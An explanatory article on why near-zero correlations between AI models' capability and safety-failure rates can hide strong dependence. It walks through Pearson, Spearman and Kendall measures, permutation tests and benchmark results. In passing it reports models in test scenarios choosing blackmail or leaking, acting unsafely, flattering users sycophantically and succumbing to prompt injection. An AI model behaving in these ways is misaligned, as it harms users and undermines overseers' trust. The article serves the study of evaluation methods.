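# Near-zero correlations between AI capability and safety: what rank-based measures and maximal correlation can detect

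## What does a correlation near zero in an AI evaluation report tell us?

AI developers, universities and government institutes test language models for both capability and safety. Capability evaluations measure how well a model does at tasks such as exam questions, mathematics or programming. Safety evaluations measure how often it does something its developers want it not to do, such as helping with a harmful request or breaking a rule in its instructions. Researchers who have both sets of results for the same models usually compare them. If safety improves by itself as models grow more capable, separate safety work matters less. If safety worsens, each new generation needs more of that work. If the two are unrelated, a capability score doesn't help predict risk.

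Researchers usually compare capability and safety using a scatter plot and a correlation. Each point is one model from the panel, the set of models that one evaluation compares. The horizontal axis shows the model's capability score, a single number for general ability, such as a benchmark result, an average of several benchmarks, or the amount of computation used in training. The vertical axis shows its failure rate, the share of test cases in which it behaves unsafely. Many authors instead plot a safety score, usually one minus the failure rate, which reverses the sign of the correlation without changing its size.

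Authors often conclude from a near-zero correlation that capability and safety are unrelated. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025), for instance, found a correlation of about 0.10 across twelve models and called capability "largely decoupled" from the propensity to misbehave. But a correlation that small is compatible with a very strong connection as well as with none.

### Zero correlation and independence

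Most of these correlations are Pearson's r, or a close relative that uses the models' ranks in place of their scores. For n models with capability scores x and failure rates y, and with x̄ and ȳ for the panel averages,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

A model adds a positive amount to the numerator if its two scores are both above average or both below, and a negative amount if one is above and the other below. The denominator rescales the total so that r runs from −1 to +1, and r equals −1 or +1 only if every point lies on one sloping straight line. Since r is proportional to the slope of the best-fitting straight line, r = 0 means that the line is flat.

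Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Capability and failure rate are independent if the distribution of failure rates is the same at every level of capability, including its average, its spread and the chance of an extreme value. If they are independent, their correlation is zero. The numerator of the formula estimates the covariance, which is the average of XY minus the product of the averages of X and Y, and these two terms are equal when X and Y are independent.

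A correlation of zero does not imply that two variables are independent. Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve (2018) give the textbook counterexample in *Statistical dependence*, Y = X² with X distributed symmetrically around zero. X determines Y completely, yet the correlation is zero because the products XY for positive and negative values of X cancel out. When they simulated 500 points from this curve with random noise added, r was −0.001.

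In one well-known case, zero correlation does imply independence: when the two quantities jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in two dimensions. The habit of treating zero correlation as independence may come partly from this case. Failure rates usually fit a normal distribution poorly, because they must lie between 0 and 100 per cent and often cluster at one end. For example, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, tested one jailbreak prompt (text meant to bypass a model's safety training) on 22 models, and eleven refused every request.

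### Nine models with a correlation of exactly zero

A small invented panel makes the problem concrete.

| Capability | Failure rate (%) | Capability minus 50 | Failure rate minus 50 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −40 | −40 | +1,600 |
| 20 | 40 | −30 | −10 | +300 |
| 30 | 60 | −20 | +10 | −200 |
| 40 | 70 | −10 | +20 | −200 |
| 50 | 90 | 0 | +40 | 0 |
| 60 | 80 | +10 | +30 | +300 |
| 70 | 50 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
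| 80 | 30 | +30 | −20 | −600 |
| 90 | 20 | +40 | −30 | −1,200 |

Both averages are 50. The positive products add up to 2,200 and the negative ones to −2,200, so r is exactly 0.

Capability nevertheless almost determines the failure rate in this panel. The failure rate rises with each model up to the fifth and falls with each one after it. The best-fitting straight line is flat, predicting a 50 per cent failure rate for every model, and is off by 22 percentage points on average. Two straight lines, one rising from 10 per cent at capability 10 to 90 per cent at capability 50 and the other falling at the same rate, are off by less than five points.

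The correlation also depends a good deal on which models are tested. Without making any arithmetical mistake, an evaluator would get r = +0.99 from the five weakest models alone and r = −0.99 from the five strongest alone.

The tent curve is the same pattern without the irregularities. Spread the models evenly over a capability scale from 0 to 1, let the failure rate climb in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 1 at capability c, and let it fall in a straight line back to 0. The average of the product XY then works out at (1 + c)/6. Subtracting the product of the averages, ¼, leaves a covariance of (2c − 1)/12. Both variances are 1/12, so

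r = 2c − 1

With the peak in the middle, r is 0. Moving the peak slightly to the right, to 0.55, gives an r of 0.10, and moving it to 0.75 gives 0.50. Capability determines the failure rate exactly in all three cases, so r for a tent curve depends only on where the peak is and doesn't measure how strong the dependence is. From here on, "the tent curve" means the one with its peak in the middle unless stated otherwise. The next section covers the empirical question of whether real failure rates ever rise and fall in this way.

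### Five situations behind a near-zero r

**True independence.** Failure rates may differ widely between models for reasons unrelated to capability. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. Two of them, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost level in hazardous knowledge but 30 points apart on a 100-point scale in resisting a persistent attacker. Part of the difference came from filters that silently dropped replies before they reached the user. If providers decided whether to install such filters without regard to their models' capability, and nothing else linked capability to failure rate, the two would be independent.

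**A balanced rise and fall.** In the nine-model example, the rising and falling halves contribute equal and opposite amounts to the numerator of r, so r is zero.

The correlation can be zero when capability changes the spread of failure rates but not their average. Suppose two models with a capability score of 20 fail 45 and 55 per cent of the time, two at 50 fail 30 and 70 per cent of the time, and two at 80 fail 10 and 90 per cent. The average is 50 per cent at every level and r is 0, but a very unsafe model becomes more likely as capability rises. Fitting a curve to the average would not reveal this, because the average stays the same. Financial returns behave similarly. Tjøstheim and colleagues simulated a standard model of them in which calm and turbulent periods persist, and successive returns had a correlation of 0.018 despite their strong dependence. Among the more capable models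 that Wang and colleagues tested, the share of decisions in which a model avoided blackmail or leaking ran from 1 to 100 per cent. That wide range is consistent with a growing spread, but establishing one would also require a narrower range among less capable models.

**Opposite trends in subgroups.** One developer's models may get safer as they get more capable while another's get less safe, and these trends can cancel out in a pooled correlation. Wang and colleagues looked for this in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Within single developers, the rank correlation between capability and safety was +0.71 for Anthropic's five models and +0.59 for OpenAI's eight, but −0.40 for Meta's four, −0.60 for Google's four, −0.90 for Qwen's five and −1.00 for Mistral's four. The weighted average was −0.14, and the correlation across all 40 models was −0.16. The figures illustrate cancellation but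 are weak evidence for it, because the groups are so small that four models would fall into perfect order, upwards or downwards, one time in twelve by chance.

**The panel may be too small.** Even if capability and failure rate are independent, r varies around zero from one panel of models to the next, with a standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) of 1/√(n − 1). For fifteen models, the standard error is 0.27. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives this figure for a rank correlation and treats it as small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. The standard error is 0.35 for nine models and still 0.16 for forty.

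Chance variation this large can create an apparent relationship as easily as it can hide a real one. Across Wang and colleagues' first nine models, general knowledge and the ability to recognise harmless agent behaviour had a rank correlation of 0.85, but across twenty models it was 0.16. The correlation between two of their safety benchmarks went from −0.64 on seven models to +0.02 on eighteen. When they drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about as often as random rankings of seven models would.

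A near-zero correlation from a small panel of models is equally suspect. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation across six models was −0.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.85 to +0.70. The paper rightly calls this result inconclusive rather than evidence against the effect it tested for.

These situations can also combine. A panel of ten may contain a rise and fall, two developers with opposite habits, and plenty of noise.

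### Shuffling, p-values and power

Statisticians distinguish the population value of a measure, which describes the whole source of the data, from the sample estimate, which is calculated from a particular panel. Although the population value on the tent curve is exactly 0, a panel of twelve models drawn from it will give a different value. The idea of a population fits AI models a little awkwardly, because nobody samples them at random. Wang and colleagues therefore present several of their correlations as descriptions of a fixed list of models and make no claim about models in general.

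The permutation test is the most transparent way to judge whether an estimate could be due to chance. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, illustrate it with Ronald Fisher's 1935 tea experiment. A colleague of Fisher's claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups got milk first, so someone who is guessing gets all eight right with probability 1/70.

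For a panel of models the procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the chosen statistic, for example the size of r ignoring its sign.
2. Leave the capability scores where they are, shuffle the failure rates among the models, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat for every possible order, or for a few thousand random ones, counting the real order as one of them.
4. Take the share of orders whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

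A computer can list all 362,880 possible orders of nine models. By convention, researchers reject independence when p is 0.05 or less. If the models are interchangeable under independence, the test wrongly rejects independence at most 5 per cent of the time, however many models are in the panel. Ritzwoller and colleagues stress that this guarantee holds for any statistic, so an analyst can replace r with a more sensitive statistic and keep the same test.

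The swap matters because the test can only detect a relationship that its statistic picks up. In the nine-model example, the size of r is 0. Every shuffle gives a value of 0 or more, so p is 1, the largest possible p-value, even though the test is working correctly.

Shuffling breaks every kind of link between the two scores, so the test's null hypothesis is independence, not just zero correlation. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) reviews DiCiccio and Romano's result on dependent but uncorrelated quantities. For these, the scatter of r across samples can differ from its scatter under shuffling, and the usual false-alarm rate no longer applies to the hypothesis of zero correlation. The difference is slight for the tent curve, where the variance of r across samples is 1.2 times its variance under shuffling. In a large panel drawn at random from the curve,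 a permutation test of r at the 5 per cent level would reject independence about 7 per cent of the time, and adding more models would not raise that rate.

That 7 per cent is the test's power, the probability that it detects a real dependence. Power depends on the statistic, the shape and strength of the relationship, and the number of models. Even for steady trends, which suit r and its rank version best, the published figures are modest. *STAMP* (2026), a study of image models, puts the power of a rank correlation test with 27 models at about 68 per cent when the true correlation is 0.5, so the test would miss a correlation of that size nearly one time in three. With 18 models, Wang and colleagues needed a true correlation of about 0.62 to reach the usual 80 per cent power.

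A non-significant result is weak evidence of independence. Jin and colleagues tested twelve models, so a rank correlation had to reach about 0.57 to be significant in a two-sided test. They found a correlation of 0.557 between hazardous knowledge and resistance to attack, with a permutation p-value of 0.062, and rightly describe the two scores as "non-redundant rather than independent".

### Why the models are the sample

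Safety benchmarks often contain thousands of prompts, but a correlation between capability and safety can still be imprecise because its sample size is the number of models. PropensityBench's scatter plot has only twelve points, although the benchmark has 5,874 tasks. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), eight phone-operating agents went through 684 safety-critical moments, and the correlation between capability and one of the safety measures was 0.239. The standard approximation puts the 95 per cent interval at roughly −0.56 to +0.81, so the paper is right to offer the figure only as a description. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), models forecast 1,339 historical measles outbreaks. With fewer than thirty models, the interval for the correlation between capability and accuracy at the longest range still ran from −0.69 to −0.03.

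More prompts measure each model's failure rate more precisely, but imprecision in those rates was seldom the main source of uncertainty. Across five of their tests, Wang and colleagues found that the largest prompt-sampling error for any model was between 13 and 25 per cent of the standard deviation between models. Even if every model had the worst of those errors on both axes, unlimited prompts would only raise a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.32, while adding a dozen models could change it much more.

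The effective sample size may be smaller than the number of models, because models from one developer share data, training methods and filters and so are not fully independent. A permutation test that shuffles the models freely treats them as independent. In the eighteen-model comparison of two safety benchmarks, the correlation was +0.02, but it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when Wang and colleagues removed one developer at a time.

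## Why might safety failures rise and then fall with capability, and has this been observed?

A model can stay harmless because it declines to do something harmful or because it isn't able to, and most failure rates don't distinguish the two. A coding agent that can't find the production database will never delete it. A more capable agent might find the database, miss the warning in the project's notes and delete everything. A much better agent may read the warning and leave the database alone.

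There is good evidence that safety failures rise as weak models become able to act. The evidence that failures fall again among the most capable models is weaker, because those models usually differ from the rest of the panel in developer, release date and safety training as well as in capability.

### Ability times willingness

Suppose each test case gives a model the opportunity to do one harmful thing. The model fails only if it is able to do it and then goes ahead, so

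failure rate = (share of cases in which the model is able) × (share of those in which it doesn't decline)

Declining here includes refusing, asking the user first, and finding a safe way to do the job. The equation is true by definition. The rise and fall comes from an assumption about how the two shares change with capability. Let capability c run from 0 to 1, and suppose that a model with capability c is able to act in a share c of cases and declines in a share c of those. The failure rate is then

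c(1 − c)

The weakest model never fails because it can't do anything, and the strongest never fails because it always declines. The failure rate peaks at 25 per cent, when c = 0.5. Models at c = 0.1 and c = 0.9 both fail in 9 per cent of cases, the first because it is unable to act nine times in ten, and the second because it nearly always declines, even though it is able to act nine times in ten.

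For models spread evenly over the scale, the average of capability times failure rate is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The average capability is 1/2 and the average failure rate is 1/6, and their product is also 1/12. The covariance is therefore zero, and so is r.

That exact zero depends on the two shares growing at the same rate. In the table below, ability stays equal to c and only the chance of declining varies.

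| Chance of declining | Failure rate | Capability at the peak | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | 1 (no fall) | +1.00 |
| c/2 | c(1 − c/2) | 1 (no fall) | +0.97 |
| 0.8c | c(1 − 0.8c) | 0.63 | +0.70 |
| c² | c(1 − c²) | 0.58 | +0.25 |
| c | c(1 − c) | 0.50 | 0 |
| √c | c(1 − √c) | 0.44 | −0.19 |

As with the tent curve, moving the peak away from the middle moves r away from zero. If the strongest model declines only 80 per cent of the time, failures fall over the top three-eighths of the scale, but r is still 0.70.

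The failure rate also depends on whether models become able to carry out an act before they learn to decline it. Suppose both shares jump from near 0 to near 1 over a short stretch of the scale. If ability comes well before declining, the failure rate rises to almost 100 per cent before it falls. The nine-model example needs a gap of this kind to reach its peak of 90 per cent, because c(1 − c) never exceeds 25 per cent. If models learn to decline an act before they can carry it out, the failure rate stays near zero throughout and there is no peak. A benchmark that mixes easy and difficult acts combines many curves that peak in different places, so its hump is lower and broader.

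Scoring can also remove the curve. Some evaluators exclude runs in which a model was unable to act, so that models don't get credit for being incapable. This rule is sensible, but it removes the ability term from c(1 − c), leaving 1 − c, a straight downward line. The same models then give an r of −1 instead of 0.

### Weak models that look safe

The phone-agent benchmark in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* distinguishes agents that avoid harm by choosing the safe action from agents that avoid harm because they are incapable. At each risky moment, such as when a payment screen appears while the agent is trying to download a song, the agent can take the safe action, take the unsafe action, or do nothing useful. The general score in the table is the agent's success rate on ordinary phone tasks.

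| Agent | General score | Nothing useful (%) | Unsafe (%) | Unsafe share when it acts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 71.5 | 9.5 | 33.3 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 48.0 | 41.5 | 79.8 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 54.1 | 28.5 | 62.1 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 38.2 | 24.6 | 39.7 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 49.3 | 34.8 | 68.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 26.6 | 14.2 | 19.3 |
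| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 27.6 | 10.4 | 14.3 |

AutoGLM and Claude have almost the same unsafe rate. AutoGLM avoids harm mostly because it does nothing useful in 71.5 per cent of cases, while Claude usually acts and usually picks the safe option.

As the general score rises, the unsafe rate goes from low to high and back to low, and the correlation between the two is 0.01. The pattern is not clear-cut, because only one model, AutoGLM, accounts for the low rate at the low-scoring end. Without it, r is −0.70. Rates also vary widely in the middle, where five agents with general scores between 47.9 and 53.0 have unsafe rates from 7.9 to 41.5 per cent. Claude's place on the general-score scale is also a little uncertain, because its score comes from a more lenient rule for judging clicks.

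An experiment in the same work gives firmer support for the claim that safety failures first rise with capability. On 200 of the cases, the researchers withheld the screenshots from the agents. The average share of cases in which an agent did nothing useful rose from 35.3 to 77.0 per cent, and the unsafe share fell from 13.0 to 4.1 per cent. As a share of the cases in which the agents acted, however, unsafe cases only fell from about 20 to 18 per cent. The models and their safety training were the same, so the agents became less harmful almost entirely because they could do less.

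Coding agents show a similar effect between two versions of one model. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models 716 tasks in isolated copies of software projects, with hazards such as malicious instructions in a build file or a note that the database was in live use. DeepSeek-V3 was incapable in 26.1 per cent of runs and its successor, V3.2, in 13.8 per cent, while the harmful rate rose from 72.4 to 79.6 per cent.

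That harmful rate excludes incapable runs. Across all runs, the harmful share rises from about 54 to 69 per cent, twice the increase in the published figures. But two versions of one model are too few to show a rise followed by a fall, and "incapable" in this benchmark includes unnecessary refusals. The incapable share also depends on the surrounding software. When Hu and colleagues ran 100 of the tasks with two other agent programs, average incapability roughly doubled, from 11 per cent to 22 per cent with one and 21 per cent with the other, while the harmful rate among the remaining runs barely changed.

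The evidence covering the widest range of model ability comes from robot planning. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to write plans for tasks such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. A program checked whether each plan reached its goal (feasibility) and whether it triggered a danger along the way. To assess safety even when a plan didn't work, they also simulated each plan as if every step could be carried out and recorded whether it stayed safe, a measure they call safety intention.

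Feasibility multiplied by safety intention accounted for 99 per cent of the variation between models in the share of plans that were both feasible and safe (R² = 0.99). This is strong support for modelling safe planning as a product of two abilities, but the fit is partly due to how a safe plan is defined. It has to be feasible, so models that can hardly plan have both a product and a safe share near zero. The fit can also be poor for a single model. For Qwen3-Next-80B in thinking mode, the product was 11 per cent, but the actual share was 3 per cent.

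Subtracting the safe plans from the feasible ones gives the share of tasks with a workable but dangerous plan. Among the eighteen open-source models, this share rose from under 1 per cent for the weakest planners to 43 per cent for the strongest, a thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Feasibility ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent, but safety intention only from 38 to 57 per cent. Failures rose with planning ability because the chance of declining a dangerous plan stayed almost constant.

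### Do failures fall again among the strongest models?

In the robot-planning data, the fall in safety failures appears only when the proprietary models are included. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a workable plan for 93 per cent of tasks, and 48 per cent of all its plans were workable but dangerous, the highest share of any model. Three other models wrote workable plans for over 98 per cent of tasks, and their shares of workable but dangerous plans were much lower: 28 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.5 per cent for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

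The dangerous share rises and then falls, yet its correlation (r) with feasibility across all 23 models is about +0.80. The whole fall occurs in the last few points of the feasibility scale, where five models are bunched together. A capability score that separated those models better would stretch out the fall and could lower r considerably. Whether a rise and fall produces a near-zero or a strong positive correlation therefore depends partly on how capability is measured.

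Capability is also a doubtful cause of the fall. The three safer models come from two developers, and their safety intention was 71 to 81 per cent, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Reasoning before answering wasn't enough by itself to reach the higher scores, since the thinking version of DeepSeek reached only 57 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training methods explain the difference. If their trend for open-source models held, matching the best proprietary model through size alone would take about 200,000 trillion parameters, more than 100,000 times the size of the largest models.

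A measure of dependence does not distinguish between causes. If capable models tend to come from developers who train them carefully, capability helps predict failures even if it doesn't affect them directly. But the cause matters a great deal when forecasting the next model's failures. On this evidence, a new open-source planner with near-perfect feasibility would be about as dangerous as DeepSeek's.

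The coding results follow a similar pattern. The share of all runs that were harmful was 54 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 57 per cent for Ling-flash-2.0, both of which were incapable in about a quarter of runs. It was between 63 and 79 per cent for nine other open models, then 53 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 47 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the benchmark has no separate capability score, so this ordering relies on the models' reputations. Qwen3.5, the only family with three sizes, shows only a slight decline, from 71 per cent for the smallest model to 70 for the middle one and 68 for the largest.

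The phone agents present the same problem. The three with the highest general scores are large general-purpose models from Anthropic, ByteDance and Google, while several in the middle are small models built to operate screens. From eight agents, we cannot tell whether the lower unsafe rates come from greater ability or from a different kind of product.

Some results are evidence against a single curve for the most capable models. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), the two most capable models were both versions of Qwen3-235B. The instruction-following version was robustly safe, while the thinking version's safety behaviour broke down easily. The paper describes capability as magnifying whatever safety profile a model already has, which would widen the spread of failure rates rather than make their average rise and then fall. An apparent trend can also fade as newer models are added.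 In the blackmail and leaking scenarios of Wang and colleagues, the rank correlation between capability and the models' behaviour had a size of 0.45 for the first 21 models but only 0.07, with the opposite sign, for the 19 added later.

### Curves across sizes and generations

Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, and since 2022 researchers have reported trends that reverse direction in such comparisons. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) examined eleven tasks on which larger models had been doing worse. On six of them, errors rose with model size and then fell once the models were large enough.

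One proposed cause is a distractor, an easier task that resembles the real one. A small model can do neither task, a medium-sized model does the easier one and so answers wrongly, and a large model does the real one. This resembles the ability-times-willingness account, with the distractor in place of the harmful act. But the mistakes were on ordinary language tasks, and the shape of the curves depended on the prompt. With a single worked example in the prompt, the curves for all eleven tasks became U-shaped or flat.

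For prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model reads, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) found the opposite pattern, with performance improving as models grew and then getting worse. The paper described this kind of weakness as likely to keep growing. Later results are more mixed. Hu and colleagues tested their thirteen models on AgentDyn, a prompt-injection benchmark for agents, and the attacks succeeded 87 per cent of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 but never against GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

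Failures can also fall and then rise in tests of harmful requests. Among ten chat models from the Qwen, Vicuna and LLaMA-2 families in 2024, safety scores on English prompts rose with size and then dropped at the largest model in each family. LLaMA-2's score fell from 85 per cent at 13 billion parameters to 77 at 70 billion. Qwen's fell only from 73.5 to 71.5, and on the Chinese versions of the prompts its 72-billion model was safer than its 14-billion one. *SafeRBench* (2025), a test of reasoning models, reports that larger models were generally safer up to a threshold, beyond which they could become too ready to help.

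Safety failures that fall and then rise with capability can also give an r near zero, but c(1 − c) doesn't explain that pattern. It would need another cause, such as a tendency to refuse that strengthens at first and then weakens, or harmful acts that only the largest models can carry out.

Three model sizes are too few to establish either shape. If the three failure rates were in random order, the middle-sized model would have the highest or lowest rate two-thirds of the time. A bend that recurs in several model families is less likely to be due to chance, but distinguishing a real curve from an accidental one still requires a formal test and many more models, as a later section discusses.

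The effect of model size on safety can reverse from one generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of the truth, in eight Gemini models. The 350 prompts included false premises and demands for praise, and the scores ran from 1 (none) to 5. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash, scoring 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3.0, the Pro models scored lower than Flash, 1.46 against 1.53. Pooling the two generations would cancel out part of the size effect.

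The averages for the generations also rise and fall. With no instruction to resist flattery, they were 1.90 for generation 2.0, 2.64 for 2.5 and 2.01 for 3.0. The main judge was a Gemini model, and it gave its own responses the lowest average. This probably did not cause the rise and fall, because in the batch of responses covering all three generations, an outside judge, DeepSeek V3, scored each generation about half a point lower.

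Ability probably doesn't explain this result, since almost any model can flatter. All three models in generation 2.5, even the smallest, gave in to demands for praise more than any model from the other two generations. This suggests that the cause lies in how Google trained that generation, although Keough does not claim to have found the mechanism. The 8,830 responses make each model's average precise, but the comparison covers only three generations.

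### Evaluations with a steady trend

Other evaluations show failures falling with capability without first rising. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen agents on 570 long tasks with simulated tools. Some users gave vague instructions and others tried to manipulate the agent. Agents that were better at following instructions were generally safer, though the main text gives no correlation coefficient. Average safe rates ranged from 3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B to 79 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

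The scoring does not seem to explain this. Chen and colleagues exclude runs that broke down technically before the agent did anything unsafe, which could hide weak models' harmless failures, but the rule seems to have removed few runs or none. For all thirteen agents, the published percentages fit whole numbers of cases out of the same totals, which add up to 570.

A more likely explanation is that even weak agents were able to fail. The simulated tools return ready-made answers, so agents don't have to handle real websites or file systems, and many of the unsafe acts take little skill. For example, an agent can fail by guessing which people to book tickets for instead of asking. If ability is close to 1 for every agent, only the chance of declining varies, and the equation predicts that failures fall steadily as capability rises. The result is strong evidence against a universal rise and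 fall, but it is compatible with the mechanism.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports the smoothest trend. A safety probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to flag, for example, a harmful request or a false statement. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families and measured each probe's error on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. For judging whether statements are true, the error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest, or by about 14 per cent with each doubling in model size. Error also fell with size in the other four families, at different rates.

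These errors measure how easily an outsider can read information from a model, not how the model behaves. A large model may represent the harm in a request clearly and still comply. The trend would affect failure rates mainly if developers used such probes to block harmful requests. Larger models would then have better filters, which would help produce the falling side of the curve.

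## Does Spearman's rho find what Pearson's r misses?

Like Pearson's r, Spearman's rho doesn't detect a balanced rise and fall in failures, because the two halves cancel out. Rho is the usual alternative to r because it handles curved trends and extreme values, as long as the trend runs in one direction, as it does in the evaluations at the end of the previous section.

### How rho and tau work

To calculate rho, replace each model's capability score with its rank in the panel, from 1 for the weakest model to n for the strongest. Do the same with the failure rates, then compute Pearson's r on the two sets of ranks. If no models tie, the formula simplifies to

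ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Rho is +1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tied models share the average of the ranks they occupy, and the shortcut formula is then no longer exact. Ties are common in safety data. The eleven models that refused every request under one jailbreak prompt would all get rank 6.

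Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if the more capable model has the higher failure rate, and discordant if it has the lower one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is easy to interpret because, without ties, the more capable model has the higher failure rate in a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all model pairs.

In the nine-model example, the capability ranks run from 1 to 9 and the failure ranks are 1, 4, 6, 7, 9, 8, 5, 3 and 2. The squared differences add up to 120, so rho is 1 − 720/720 = 0. For tau, the five weakest models form ten concordant pairs and the four strongest form six discordant ones. Of the twenty pairs with one model from each group, eight are concordant and twelve discordant. That makes 18 of each, so tau is also 0. A permutation test based on the absolute value of either measure gives a p-value of 1,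 as it did for r.

### What ranking does fix

Suppose five models used 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of training compute and failed 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. The failure rate falls by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, but r is only −0.76, because the largest model lies so far from the others that a straight line fits poorly. Rho is −1. Taking the logarithm of compute would also bring r to −1, but rho doesn't require the analyst to know which transformation to use.

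Ranking also helps when a benchmark is too easy for the best models. The five robot planners at the top of the feasibility scale, where dangerous plans became rarer, have nearly the same raw scores. Ranking spreads them over more than a fifth of the axis. But it also treats a half-point gap between adjacent models the same as a thirty-point gap, so luck on a few questions could reorder closely matched models. This had little effect on Wang and colleagues' rankings. When they redrew the test questions at random, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or higher on every benchmark where they could run the check.

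Extreme values affect rho less than they affect r. Among the eight phone agents in the previous section, AutoGLM's general score was 21 points below the next lowest. The correlation between general score and unsafe rate is 0.01 with r but −0.30 with rho, because ranking places AutoGLM just one step below its neighbour. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using language models to rate words, says that a larger r means the correlation depends mostly on items at the ends of the scale, while a larger rho means it comes mainly from the middle and some items at the ends deviate from it.

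Rho reduces the influence of outliers such as AutoGLM, but AutoGLM is the only agent on the rising side of the curve, and so the only evidence for a rise. With eight agents, the standard error is 0.38, so neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

*Myths About Linear and Monotonic Associations* (Van den Heuvel and Zhan, 2022) gives examples of curved, one-directional relationships for which r is the better test of dependence, and of straight-line relationships for which rho and tau are better. The usual advice to use r for straight lines and rho for curves is therefore too simple.

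### Why ranking doesn't remove a rise and fall

Ranking changes the spacing of the points but not their order, so it can straighten a curve that always rises. No change of spacing can straighten a curve that rises and then falls.

The tent curve gives an exact result. Let c be the share of the panel that is less capable than the model at the peak. The share of models with a failure rate below y is cy from the rising side plus (1 − c)y from the falling side, which adds up to y. Each model's failure rate is therefore already equal to its rank, expressed as a share of the panel. The same is true of capability, because the models are evenly spread. The earlier calculation for r then applies unchanged, giving

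ρ = 2c − 1

Tau has the same value, and the reason is easier to see. Two models picked at random are both on the rising side with probability c², which makes the pair concordant, and both on the falling side with probability (1 − c)², which makes it discordant. If one model is on each side, the more capable one is equally likely to have the higher or the lower failure rate, so these pairs cancel out. Tau is therefore c² − (1 − c)², which equals 2c − 1. *Tau-Rho Equality and Other Dependence Measures of a Subclass of Factorizable Copulas* (Yanpaisan, Santiwipanont and colleagues, 2026) proves that tau and rho are equal for any zigzag of straight lines that each run the full height of the scale.

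For r, c is the peak's position on the capability scale, while for rho it is the share of models in the panel with capability below the peak. Switching to a capability score that ranks the models in the same order can therefore change r but not rho. Adding a few weak models to the panel changes rho even if the curve stays the same.

Rho is zero only if the peak falls in the middle of the panel. If the peak is at 0.8, rho is +0.6, which most readers would take as good evidence that failures rise with capability. But within the strongest fifth of the panel, the failure rate drops from its highest value to its lowest.

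A partial fall is even harder to detect. Suppose failures fall only as fast as they rose, so the strongest models end up partway down. If a share f of the models is past the peak, with f no more than half, failures rise and then fall symmetrically across the most capable 2f of the panel. Among the remaining models, failures always rise with capability. Rho is then 1 − (2f)³.

| Models past the peak | ρ if failures fall all the way back | ρ if failures fall as fast as they rose |
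|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.80 | +0.99 |
| 20% | +0.60 | +0.94 |
| 30% | +0.40 | +0.78 |
| 40% | +0.20 | +0.49 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

In a finite panel, rho may not be exactly zero even when the peak is in the middle. In *On relationships between Chatterjee's and Spearman's correlation coefficients*, Qingyang Zhang (2023) calculates that rho's magnitude is 3/(2n) for a regular V-shaped set of ranks with an odd number of points. It therefore shrinks as the panel grows, from 0.17 for nine models to 0.04 for 39. Turning the V upside down changes only the sign.

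Zhang also ran simulations with 20 to 100 points. The Spearman test detected the dependence in a noisy straight line more than 98 per cent of the time with 60 points, but its power was extremely low on a noisy parabola and a noisy wave. Chatterjee's xi, a rank-based measure covered in the next section, did much better on both curves.

### Adding stronger models can reverse the sign

Rho depends on how many models lie on each side of the peak, so it changes as developers release new models. The table below builds up the nine-model example from weakest to strongest, then adds two invented successors with capabilities of 100 and 110 and failure rates of 5 and 2 per cent.

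| Models in the panel | ρ |
|---|---|
| 5 | +1.00 |
| 6 | +0.94 |
| 7 | +0.61 |
| 8 | +0.24 |
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.27 |
| 11 | −0.45 |

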